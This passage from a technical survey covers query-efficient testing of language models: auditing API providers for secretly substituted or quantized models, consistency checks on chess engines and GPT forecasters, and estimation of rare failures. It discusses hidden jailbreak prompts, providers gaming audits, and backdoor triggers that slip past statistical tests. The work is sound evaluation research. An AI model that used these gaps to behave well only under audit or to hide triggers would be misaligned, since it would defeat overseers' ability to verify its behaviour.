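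Comparing scores instead of the texts themselves can hide differences between models. By the data processing inequality, which Canonne describes as a crucial property of total variation distance, applying the same function to both models' outputs can bring their distributions closer together but never further apart. So if the score distributions differ, the text distributions must differ too, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose one model recommends the correct dose of a drug and another recommends ten times as much. If both are polite and receive the same toxicity score, the distance between their texts is 1, but the distance between their toxicity scores is 0.

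### Reading probabilities

Some interfaces report how probable an output was as well as the output itself. If the tester can look up P(x) and Q(x) for any text x, it can write the distance as an average over texts drawn from P:

d(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)).

The total variation distance between P and Q is the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over samples x drawn from P. This is because the distance is defined as half the sum of the absolute differences |P(x) − Q(x)|, and the outcomes with P(x) > Q(x) account for exactly half of that sum. Each term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 samples are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether there are 365 possible outcomes or 10¹²⁷⁷. Because this method estimates the distance itself, a test that tolerates small differences needs no extra samples.

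*Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) finds a similar benefit in a setting where noise contaminates the samples and the tester can use queries to verify some of them. Its lower bounds on the trade-off between samples and verifications no longer hold if the tester is also given the probabilities of the contaminated distribution.

However, the tester has to trust the reported probabilities. A provider could return one model's text with another model's probabilities, unless it also has to prove they are correct, for example through an interactive proof. Many interfaces report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, or none at all.

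### Choosing how the answer begins

In the conditional-sampling model, the tester chooses any set of outcomes and receives a sample from the distribution restricted to that set. This makes the secret half easy to detect. We take a day y that the model has already output and another day x at random, then request ten samples restricted to x and y. If the model uses only half the days, then about half the time x is not one of them and all ten samples are y. With a uniform model, all ten would be y with probability 1/1,024. The number of samples needed no longer depends on k, and Canonne, Ron and Servedio proved that on the order of 1/ε² conditional samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to test uniformity in general.

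A language model doesn't offer this kind of access directly. Telling it to choose between x and y changes the prompt, and the new output distribution may differ from the original distribution restricted to x and y.

Subcube queries are more limited. Each outcome is a list of n yes/no features, and the tester fixes some features and samples the rest. Canonne, Chen, Kamath, Levi and Waingarten showed that about √n/ε² such queries are enough to test uniformity, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 300 features, √n is about 17, while a tester using only ordinary samples would need about 10⁴⁵ of them.

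Prefix sampling, in which the tester supplies the beginning of an answer and the model continues it, is a special case that language models can provide. It fixes the first tokens but can't fix a later one. It still helps a great deal when comparing a model P with a known model Q. Consider texts whose first i tokens come from P and whose remaining tokens come from Q. As i goes from 0 to L, the length of the text, the distribution changes from Q to P in L steps. Each step changes the source of a single token, so by the triangle inequality

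d(P, Q) ≤ the sum, over the L positions, of the average next-token distance,

where the average is over beginnings written by P. If P and Q are ε-far, the next-token distance must average at least ε/L over all positions and beginnings. The tester can therefore compare next tokens, with 50,000 possible outcomes, instead of whole texts. This requires a number of samples on the order of √50,000/(ε/L)², up to logarithmic factors for differences concentrated in a few beginnings. For 20 tokens and ε = 0.1, this is about 9 million samples instead of more than 10⁴⁷. It is still expensive, and the provider must really continue the given text with the model under test.

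### Which model is behind the interface?

Companies that sell access to an open model may secretly run a cheaper version of it, such as a quantized one, which stores the weights with fewer bits. A customer sees only the model's text, so checking whether the provider runs the advertised model is a problem in closeness testing.

Gao and colleagues tried several tests on this problem. Counting exact matches hardly works for long answers, because a small sample may contain no duplicates. Their best test counts how many tokens match at the same positions in two answers. It rejects if answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, its median probability of detecting quantization or watermarking was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and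 flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit.

A rejection is good evidence that the distributions differ on the chosen prompts. But the test only compares how often each token appears at each position, so it misses changes in how the tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes, safe" or "no, dangerous" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, dangerous" or "no, safe" with equal probability. The test can't distinguish them.

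Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the known reference model to compute a score. Zhu and colleagues presented the test at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It works as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider, once each, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
2. Score every answer by how surprising the trusted copy finds its tokens. At each position the copy ranks all tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
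3. For each prompt, find where the provider's score falls among the 100 reference scores, as a fraction from 0 to 1, breaking ties at random.
4. Reject if the 100 fractions are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, according to the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity.

If the provider runs the right model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers. The auditor can therefore test whether 100 numbers are uniformly distributed instead of testing an enormous distribution over texts. The prompts also look like normal traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize the audit and behave well during it.

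To evaluate the test, Zhu and colleagues sent a share of the requests to a substitute model and measured how often the test detected the substitution. They averaged this detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, its permitted false-alarm rate. The table compares the results with those of Gao and colleagues' test, each using 100 calls to the provider.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
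|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

A hidden jailbreak prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety training, changes almost every answer and is easy to detect. Neither test reliably detects 8-bit quantization. The rank-based test is less sensitive to formatting. When one provider left out a space at the start of each answer, Gao and colleagues' test rejected every time. With the space restored, its rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

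The rank-based test requires the model's weights to be public, and Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how it works. The test pools the fractions from all prompts, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a substitute gives unusually predictable answers to half the prompts and unusually surprising ones to the other half, the pooled fractions may still look uniform. The test also misses rare changes. If a provider diverts 1% of requests, an audit of 100 prompts contains one diverted answer on average, which is far too few to noticeably change the pooled distribution.

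### Allowing for small changes

A company that updates its model expects some change, so an exact test of equality would raise an alarm after every update. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) describes a test that allows change up to a tolerance ε. The test sends each prompt to the old and new versions and scores both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. It then bets that the scores differ.

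The bet uses a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier prompts, whose output stays strictly between −½ and ½. If the old version's answer scores b and the new version's scores b′, the test multiplies its wealth, which starts at 1, by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The distance between the versions is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The test rejects when it does, so an auditor can check after every prompt and stop early without raising the false-alarm rate above 1/20.

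Because φ lies between −½ and ½, this distance is at most the total variation distance. So if the test rejects, we can conclude at the 5% level that the distributions of the texts themselves differ by more than ε in total variation.

For a strict audit of toxicity, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama3-8B-Instruct and the same model with different sampling settings. Using up to 4,000 samples per run, the test detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. In a translation audit, they set ε to 0.0072, the estimated effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. When they replaced the model with a much better translator, the test detected the change in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

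A model can change completely without being detected by the test if its scores stay the same, and some behaviours, such as deception, have no reliable score. Richter and colleagues also point out that the test is not designed for backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the distance on ordinary prompts is at most one in a million, which is well within the tolerance.

### Comparison with an automaton

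An auditor might also want to replace the model with something simple enough to analyse completely. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighted automata for this purpose. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each transition between states produces a token and carries a weight. To find the probability of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path that produces it and adds the products. If a language model's distribution were close to that of an automaton, properties proved for the automaton would hold approximately for the model.

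The identity test by Agarwal and colleagues first finds a length θ that the automaton's texts rarely exceed. It rejects if too many of the model's texts are longer than θ, and runs a tolerant test on the rest. If there are k possible texts of length up to θ, the test needs on the order of √k/ε² + k/log k samples for a fixed failure probability. For an alphabet of two symbols and θ = 20, k is about 2 million and k/log k about 144,000. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the same length requires more than 10⁹¹ samples. They acknowledge this exponential growth and have not run the method on real transformers.

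The guarantee also can't hold as stated. The tester must accept every distribution at distance less than ε and reject every one at distance more than ε, but two distributions just on either side of ε can be so similar that no fixed number of samples distinguishes them. A correct version would need a gap between the acceptance and rejection thresholds, as in ordinary tolerant testing. Even then, an accepted model could produce dangerous texts that the automaton never produces, as long as their total probability was small enough.

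### Sampling noise and real inconsistency

Random variation can make a model fail consistency checks even when its average forecasts are consistent. Suppose a model's forecasts vary between calls with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and its average probabilities for every event and its negation sum to 100%. The sum of two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If a check fails when the sum differs from 100% by more than 20 points, about 0.5% of checks fail by chance, assuming normally distributed noise. We would expect 47 such failures in 10,000 checks, so a single real inconsistency would be hard to distinguish from them.

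Repeating only the failed checks solves most of this problem. If we ask both questions of each failed check another 25 times and average the new answers, the standard deviation of the sum falls to 1.4 points. Checks that failed only because of noise then pass, leaving the real inconsistencies. This adds about 2,400 queries to the original 20,000. The new averages must exclude the original answers, because we selected those for being extreme.

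The first round can still miss real violations. If two probabilities sum to 125% on average, a single check detects the violation about 76% of the time. Lowering the first threshold to 15 points raises this to 92%, but then about 340 checks go to the second round because of noise, which requires 17,000 extra queries.

For yes/no answers, we can apply the rule to distributions by requiring the share of "yes" answers to a question to equal the share of "no" answers to its negation. Checking this is closeness testing with two outcomes. A model that flips a fair coin for every answer satisfies this rule, but its answers to a question and its negation contradict each other half the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model's underlying estimates are consistent should compare the shares. Someone who will act on a single answer should count contradictions between single answers, including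 those caused by noise.

Making the model deterministic by always taking its most likely answer can exaggerate inconsistency. A model that answers "yes" 51% of the time to one wording and 49% of the time to another would appear to contradict itself completely, although the distributions are only 0.02 apart.

The answers to two harmless rewordings of a question can differ by more than sampling noise, as they did for Fisher. Acharyya and colleagues propose a test that allows for such differences. The user defines a set of rewordings that should not change the answer. The test samples several of them, runs each one through the model repeatedly, and estimates its share of "yes" answers. It does the same for a new question and rejects only if the new share differs from every other share by more than a threshold. A rejection indicates that the new question changes the answers more than harmless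 rewording does, and the probability of a false alarm is controlled when the number of samples is large.

The analysis covers only yes/no answers, and the user must judge which rewordings are harmless. Sampling more rewordings also makes real differences harder to detect, since the estimated share of "yes" answers for one of them may land near the new question's share by chance. The main limitation is that the test treats a model's sensitivity to wording as normal variation. If harmless rewordings produce anything from 10% to 90% "yes", almost any new question will pass. Under the paraphrase rule of Fluri and colleagues, the same spread would be a serious inconsistency.

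Repeated sampling is useful for confirming a suspected fault but inefficient for finding one. If a fault occurs only on rare prompts, sending an ordinary prompt a hundred times reveals no more than sending it once. If it occurs at random on every prompt, a hundred different prompts are as good as a hundred repetitions of one. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect should therefore send each prompt once and repeat only those with suspicious answers.

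## Guided search for violations in strong models

If violations can lie anywhere, no search strategy does much better than random checking. In a trained model, violations may be easier to find if the evaluator can measure whether the search is getting closer. The evaluator can use the size of an inconsistency, since a pair of probabilities that sums to 115% is closer to a serious failure than one that sums to 103%. With white-box access, the evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output.

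### A slope or an isolated point

The earlier model with 300 yes/no features fails exactly when 20 of them have particular values. Random search needs about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding a failure. If the inconsistency grows by 5 percentage points for each of the 20 features that has the right value, the evaluator can start from any input, switch one feature at a time and keep every switch that increases the inconsistency. This sets all 20 features correctly within 301 checks.

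The same procedure fails if the model is consistent until all 20 values are right. Every switch leaves the inconsistency at zero, so the evaluator learns only that one more input causes no violation. A gradient doesn't help either if the output is flat everywhere around the trigger.

A partial signal can be enough to guide the search. Suppose the 20 features form four groups of five, and the inconsistency rises only when all five features in a group have the right values. A random input completes at least one group about once in eight attempts. The evaluator can then switch each of the 300 features in turn to see which five matter, hold those fixed, and vary the rest until another group is complete, repeating this until all four are. Finding the failure takes about 1,000 checks on average, because the search needs four events of probability 2⁻⁵ instead of one event of probability 2⁻²⁰.

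### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

The experiments that Fluri and colleagues published in 2023 show how rare contradictions can be in a strong model. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. Leela evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions, or nodes, it explores. The standard setting in the experiments was 400 nodes. An evaluation is the expected result of the game, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The paper used four rules:

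- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it must not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the engine considers best should not change the evaluation either.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

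The positions for the first three rules came from the middle of master-level games. Such games rarely reach positions without pawns, so the fourth rule was tested on randomly generated pawnless positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. The test applied seven symmetries to each of these positions and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold.

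| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

The rule on recommended moves isn't quite exact, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on. The paper puts this effect at about 1/N when N half-moves remain. With 50 half-moves left it is 0.02, which is below the lowest threshold.

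Some of the rare failures were severe. Rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

Random checking could still find such cases. For recommended moves, finding a difference above 0.5 with 95% probability takes about 10,000 checks. All the Leela experiments together took 73.5 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

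### Breeding worse positions

Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which needs only black-box access. It started with 1,000 random positions without pawns and scored each by how much its evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It selected high-scoring positions, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes, such as moving one piece to an empty square. It restarted with new random positions after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had examined 50,000 positions. The table compares three runs of the algorithm against random sampling of the same number of positions, all with Leela at 1,600 nodes.

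| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic search, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic search, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic search, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The paper summarizes its result as genetic search finding up to 9 times more failures, which matches the first run at the 0.75 threshold. The second run's ratio was higher, and the three authors had earlier announced a factor of up to 40, based on rates of 0.4% and 0.01%. None of these ratios is precise, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only five. Genetic search may also find closely related failures, so 45 failures don't necessarily represent 45 separate faults.

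Random sampling found more of the mild failures, possibly because the genetic search used only one symmetry. If the random baseline took the largest difference over seven symmetries, as in the main experiment, each position had more chances to show a small difference.

The improvement at high thresholds suggests that the size of Leela's inconsistencies changes gradually between similar positions, at least in part, since positions with moderate errors led the search to positions with larger ones. But a guided search that finds no violations gives no upper limit on the violation rate, because the rule of three requires independent random checks.

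### A stronger engine costs more to check

When Leela explores more nodes, it contradicts itself less often, but each evaluation also takes more computation. For recommended moves, Fluri and colleagues measured these failure rates:

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
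| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

When the number of nodes increases from 400 to 3,200, the number of failures falls by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and 6.6 at the highest. Finding one failure at random therefore takes 3 to 6.6 times as many checks. Each check requires eight times as much computation, so the total computation grows by a factor of about 24 to 53.

At the 0.25 threshold, a 95% chance of detecting a violation requires about 1,500 checks at 400 nodes per position and 10,000 at 3,200. Each check evaluates two positions, so the total rises from 1.2 million nodes to 64 million. The number of checks grows by a factor of about 6.6, but because the published rates are rounded, the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 10.

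This calculation covers only one chess engine and one rule. Stockfish, another leading engine, gives a rough comparison. Fluri and colleagues ran a version with handwritten evaluation rules at 81,000 nodes and at 4.1 million, about 50 times more. Failures above 0.5 fell from 1.2% to 0.2% for recommended moves and from 6.9% to 0.4% for board transformations. By the same calculation, finding one such failure took about 300 to 900 times more computation at the larger node count.

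Playing strength alone doesn't determine consistency. At 4.1 million nodes, this version played about as well as a neural-network version of Stockfish at 81,000 nodes, but it failed less often on all four rules at the 0.5 threshold. These results don't show that language models would follow the same pattern if given more time to reason.

### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

Language models in 2023 gave inconsistent answers so often that a few random checks were enough to detect the problem. Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule. They asked each question three times at temperature 0, the least random setting, and used the median answer. The table shows the share of checks with a violation score above 0.2.

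| Rule | Checks | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity score is based on the rank correlation between the five forecasts and their years, and it exceeds 0.2 only if the correlation is below 0.6. Swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years in a perfectly ordered series lowers the correlation only to 0.9, so GPT-4's 16% includes only badly disordered series.

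GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo under the first three rules. Under Bayes' rule, GPT-4 failed 30 checks and GPT-3.5-turbo failed 35, a difference that could be due to chance. Random variation between answers explains only a small part of the failures. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of strong violations was about 31% with four different wordings of a question, but 6% with the same wording repeated four times. In many of its worst negation failures, it misread the question, for example by missing the word "not".

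The bail test produced far fewer contradictions. For each of 1,560 suspects in a public dataset, Fluri and colleagues made ten variants, five with a milder criminal record and five with a worse one, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. At temperature 0, they counted violations in 78 cases (5%), including some where the model moved from denying bail to "undecided" when the record got worse. Only ten were reversals between yes and no. At temperature 0.5, they counted 21 violations, two of them reversals.

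The paper attributes the low rate to each case having few features, which lets the model apply simple rules. Ten variants per suspect gave 15,600 comparisons, so if each of the 78 cases involved one bad comparison, 0.5% of the comparisons were violations.

### Measurements since then

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and put all violations on one scale. Their arbitrage metric treats a model's probabilities as prices at which it accepts bets, and measures the profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever happens. For an event and its negation with probabilities a and b, the profit is

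−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, which the paper uses as the failure threshold for every rule. With a = 0.89 and b = 0.01, the sum is also off by 10 points, but the profit is about 0.057. The metric gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100% because a small change in probability there makes a large difference to the odds.

The paper tested eight language models with up to 500 checks per rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed between 18% and 66% of them, depending on the rule and on whether the questions came from forecasting websites or news articles. It failed more than half of the negation checks in both sets of questions. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2023, when a negation sum had to be off by 20 points to count as a failure. Even at an 18% failure rate, sixteen random checks find a failure with 95% probability,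 so guided search would save very few checks. But o1-mini dates from 2024, and the much stronger models of 2026 may fail at different rates.

Consistency may also be related to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared each model's violations with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the actual outcomes. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

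Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate.

Fluri and colleagues had found a similar effect with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but five more paraphrase checks and five more Bayes' rule checks failed. An evaluator therefore has good reason to keep some consistency rules secret from the developer.

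### Using the model's attention

With white-box access, an evaluator can find which part of an input to change. Fluri and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that predicts from the facts of a legal case whether the European Convention on Human Rights was violated. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning should not change the prediction. They used 500 cases, with paraphrases that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote and they checked by hand.

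Rewording randomly chosen facts changed the verdict only in some cases where the original prediction was already close to 50%. The classifier's attention weights determine how much each fact contributes to the prediction. Rewording the fact with the largest weight reversed the verdict in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, and in 7% of the others.

Reading the attention weights takes no extra queries. Without access to them, an evaluator could remove one fact at a time and see which removal changes the prediction most, which takes one query per fact. Either method helps only if the prediction depends heavily on a few facts. This classifier had a layer that assigned one weight to each fact, whereas a large language model has many layers of attention and no single weight that measures a sentence's importance.

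### Skipping calls that can't matter

An evaluator can also save queries without knowing where the violations are. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, IJCAI 2025) presents a tool called LAZ, which skips a call to the model if no possible answer could still change the result of the check.

In the bail test, for example, a suspect who is denied bail must still be denied it with a worse record. If the model grants bail on the original record, this rule can't fail, so there is no need to query the model on the worse one. One of the paper's own examples is a program that lands a spacecraft in a simulation. It plays ten games from a normal start and ten from an easier one, and it should win at least as many of the easier games. If it has won six normal games and two easier ones, with three easier games left, it can win at most five easier games in total,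 so LAZ reports a failure without playing the remaining games.

LAZ also tries different orders of the calls on a small share of the tests and then uses the fastest. Isychev and colleagues applied it to 32 rules in five domains, including images, speech and tables of personal data. LAZ found the same number of violations as the tool it extends, skipped up to 47% of the calls, and ran a median of 33% and a maximum of 60% more tests per second.

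These savings require no assumption about the model beyond the range of its possible answers. But they reduce the cost of each check, not the number of checks. If a check takes two calls, at least one is always necessary, so the cost can fall by half at most. In the earlier example with a violation rate of one in a billion, skipping 47% of the calls would reduce the bill from $30 million to about $16 million. Some rules allow no savings, such as the negation rule with numerical probabilities, where the second answer always decides whether the check passes.

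### Estimating failures nobody has seen

If failures are too rare to find, an evaluator may still be able to estimate how often they occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem with small transformers of one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could make only 65,536 calls to the model.

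The first approach, importance sampling, makes a rare output common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a model fails only if three particular tokens appear, each independently with probability 1/1,000, so the failure rate is one in a billion. If the evaluator raises each probability to 1/2, one input in eight fails. Each failing input was 125 million times less likely under the original distribution, so the evaluator gives it a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying this weight by the new failure rate of 1/8 gives the original rate of 10⁻⁹.

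The evaluator doesn't know the three tokens in advance, so Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One version treated each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which can also find tokens that work only in combination, and it did better on the larger models. Both versions depend on the search reaching the inputs that produce the target output. If it finds only one of two equally common triggers, the estimate will usually be half the true value, and if it finds neither, the estimate is zero.

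The second approach doesn't need to find a failing input. In these models, the transformer's last step turns a list of 512 internal activations into a score for every token. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations from each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

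Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat random sampling. However, before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. They did this partly because many estimates were zero, and their score is undefined at zero.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) introduced a score that allows estimates of zero, which makes this adjustment unnecessary. Using the same models and input distributions, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

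Their own method works in stages, much like the search for four groups of features. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies slightly, without letting them fall below the current threshold. If a tenth of the population survives each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

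This method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and more accurate on all three models when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally on a logarithmic scale. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An evaluator who wants to rule out a catastrophe may therefore reasonably prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition. This method also assumes that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations describes very unusual ones. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to the distribution fitting those unusual activations poorly.

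Wu and Hilton illustrate the advantage of estimating without searching with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code. The estimate is only as good as this assumption. Suppose a developer plants a trigger that changes the activations on only a few inputs. If the sample misses those inputs, both activation-based methods return the same estimate as they would for a clean model. Despite having white-box access, they use only the sampled activations and the model's last step, so they don't examine the part of the model that contains the trigger.

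These experiments also concern single tokens, while harmful behaviour usually involves a longer answer. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. The method alters the model's activations to make such answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct the estimate for this change.

Jones and colleagues (2025) instead study how risks grow when a model receives many more queries in use than in testing. Their method, as Parulekar and Liu explain it, starts from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces a given behaviour. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk over a larger number of queries.

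Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries, 10⁻⁵ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. If this trend continues, the highest among 10 million queries will be about 0.1, and a user who sends that query will see the behaviour one time in ten. The forecast depends on the trend continuing across a thousand times as many queries as were tested. An isolated trigger that causes the behaviour every time, but occurs in only one query in a million, would probably be missing from the 10,000 test queries and so would not affect the trend.

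## Self-correction and proofs as alternatives to searching

The methods so far look for failing inputs or estimate how common they are. If the correct function has enough structure, we can instead compute reliable answers from an unreliable model without finding any of its errors. This technique, called self-correction, comes from the same work on program checking as the linearity test.

Suppose f agrees with some linear function on 99% of all inputs. As we saw, two queries are enough to recover that function's value at any input x. We draw a random input r and compute

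f(x ⊕ r) − f(r).

Since r and x ⊕ r are each uniformly random, the result is wrong with probability at most 2%, even if f(x) itself is wrong. If we repeat this with eleven independent choices of r and take the majority, the outcome is wrong only if at least six votes are. The probability of that is at most

Σ C(11, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸,

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of eleven. So 22 queries bring the error below one in ten million at every input, including the wrong rows, and we never learn which rows those are.

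Rare errors are hard to find but easy to correct. If one row in a million is wrong, a single vote has at most a two-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If a table of 2³⁰⁰ rows has one wrong row, no practical search will find it, but a single vote at that row will almost certainly give the right value. The method stops working when a quarter of the rows are wrong, because f can then be equally close to two linear functions.

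Many robust rules can be turned into self-correctors by solving the check for one of its terms. For polynomials of degree 2 modulo a prime, the check on four evenly spaced points gives

f(x) = 3f(x + h) − 3f(x + 2h) + f(x + 3h).

For a random direction h, each of the three points on the right is uniformly random, so if 1% of the rows are wrong, a vote is wrong at most 3% of the time.

### Which tasks allow it

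A task is randomly self-reducible if we can compute the correct answer at any input from the correct answers at random inputs, where the distribution of each random input doesn't depend on the original one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts modulo a fixed number but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, we draw a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right. This version requires the errors to be scattered at random, because if the program got every sum starting with x wrong, the first call would fail for every u.

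Forecasting has the same weakness. To estimate the probability that the 10,000th climber reaches the top of Everest between dates a and c, we could pick a random date b in between and add the model's answers for the two shorter ranges. But one of those ranges always starts at a. If the model is wrong about every range that starts or ends at a, only 0.05% of the table for 3,650 dates is wrong, yet every estimate made this way for a range starting at a fails. No other combination of ranges avoids this, because only ranges that start or end at a contain information about it. Most forecasting questions have less structure than this. The negation rule, for example, connects each question only to its negation.

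In chess, a position without pawns or castling rights has eight rotated and reflected versions, all with the same true value. Because these versions are not random positions, an engine that misjudges one may misjudge all eight. Similarly, the four options of a multiple-choice question can appear in 24 orders. A majority vote over random orders removes a model's bias toward the first option or a memorized letter, but it doesn't help if the model misunderstands the question. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) calls such shuffling only "somewhat reminiscent" of self-correction.

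These rules can still make answers consistent, even if they can't make them correct. Averaging the evaluations of all eight versions of a chess position gives each version the same value, so the result obeys the symmetry rule exactly, but this takes eight queries instead of one. If a model gives an event 70% and its negation 50%, we can average 70% with 100% − 50% and report 60% and 40%. Both methods remove every violation of one rule without a search, but the new answers may violate other rules and be no more accurate, as with the forecaster that adjusts its answers until they agree.

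### Evaluating on data the model may have seen

Talwar uses self-correction for a different problem. Developers train large models on much of the internet, so a model may have seen the questions and answers of a public test. Suppose an evaluator has n such questions, drawn from the distribution of actual use, and wants to estimate the model's accuracy over that distribution. Talwar asks when this is possible without assuming anything about how the model was trained.

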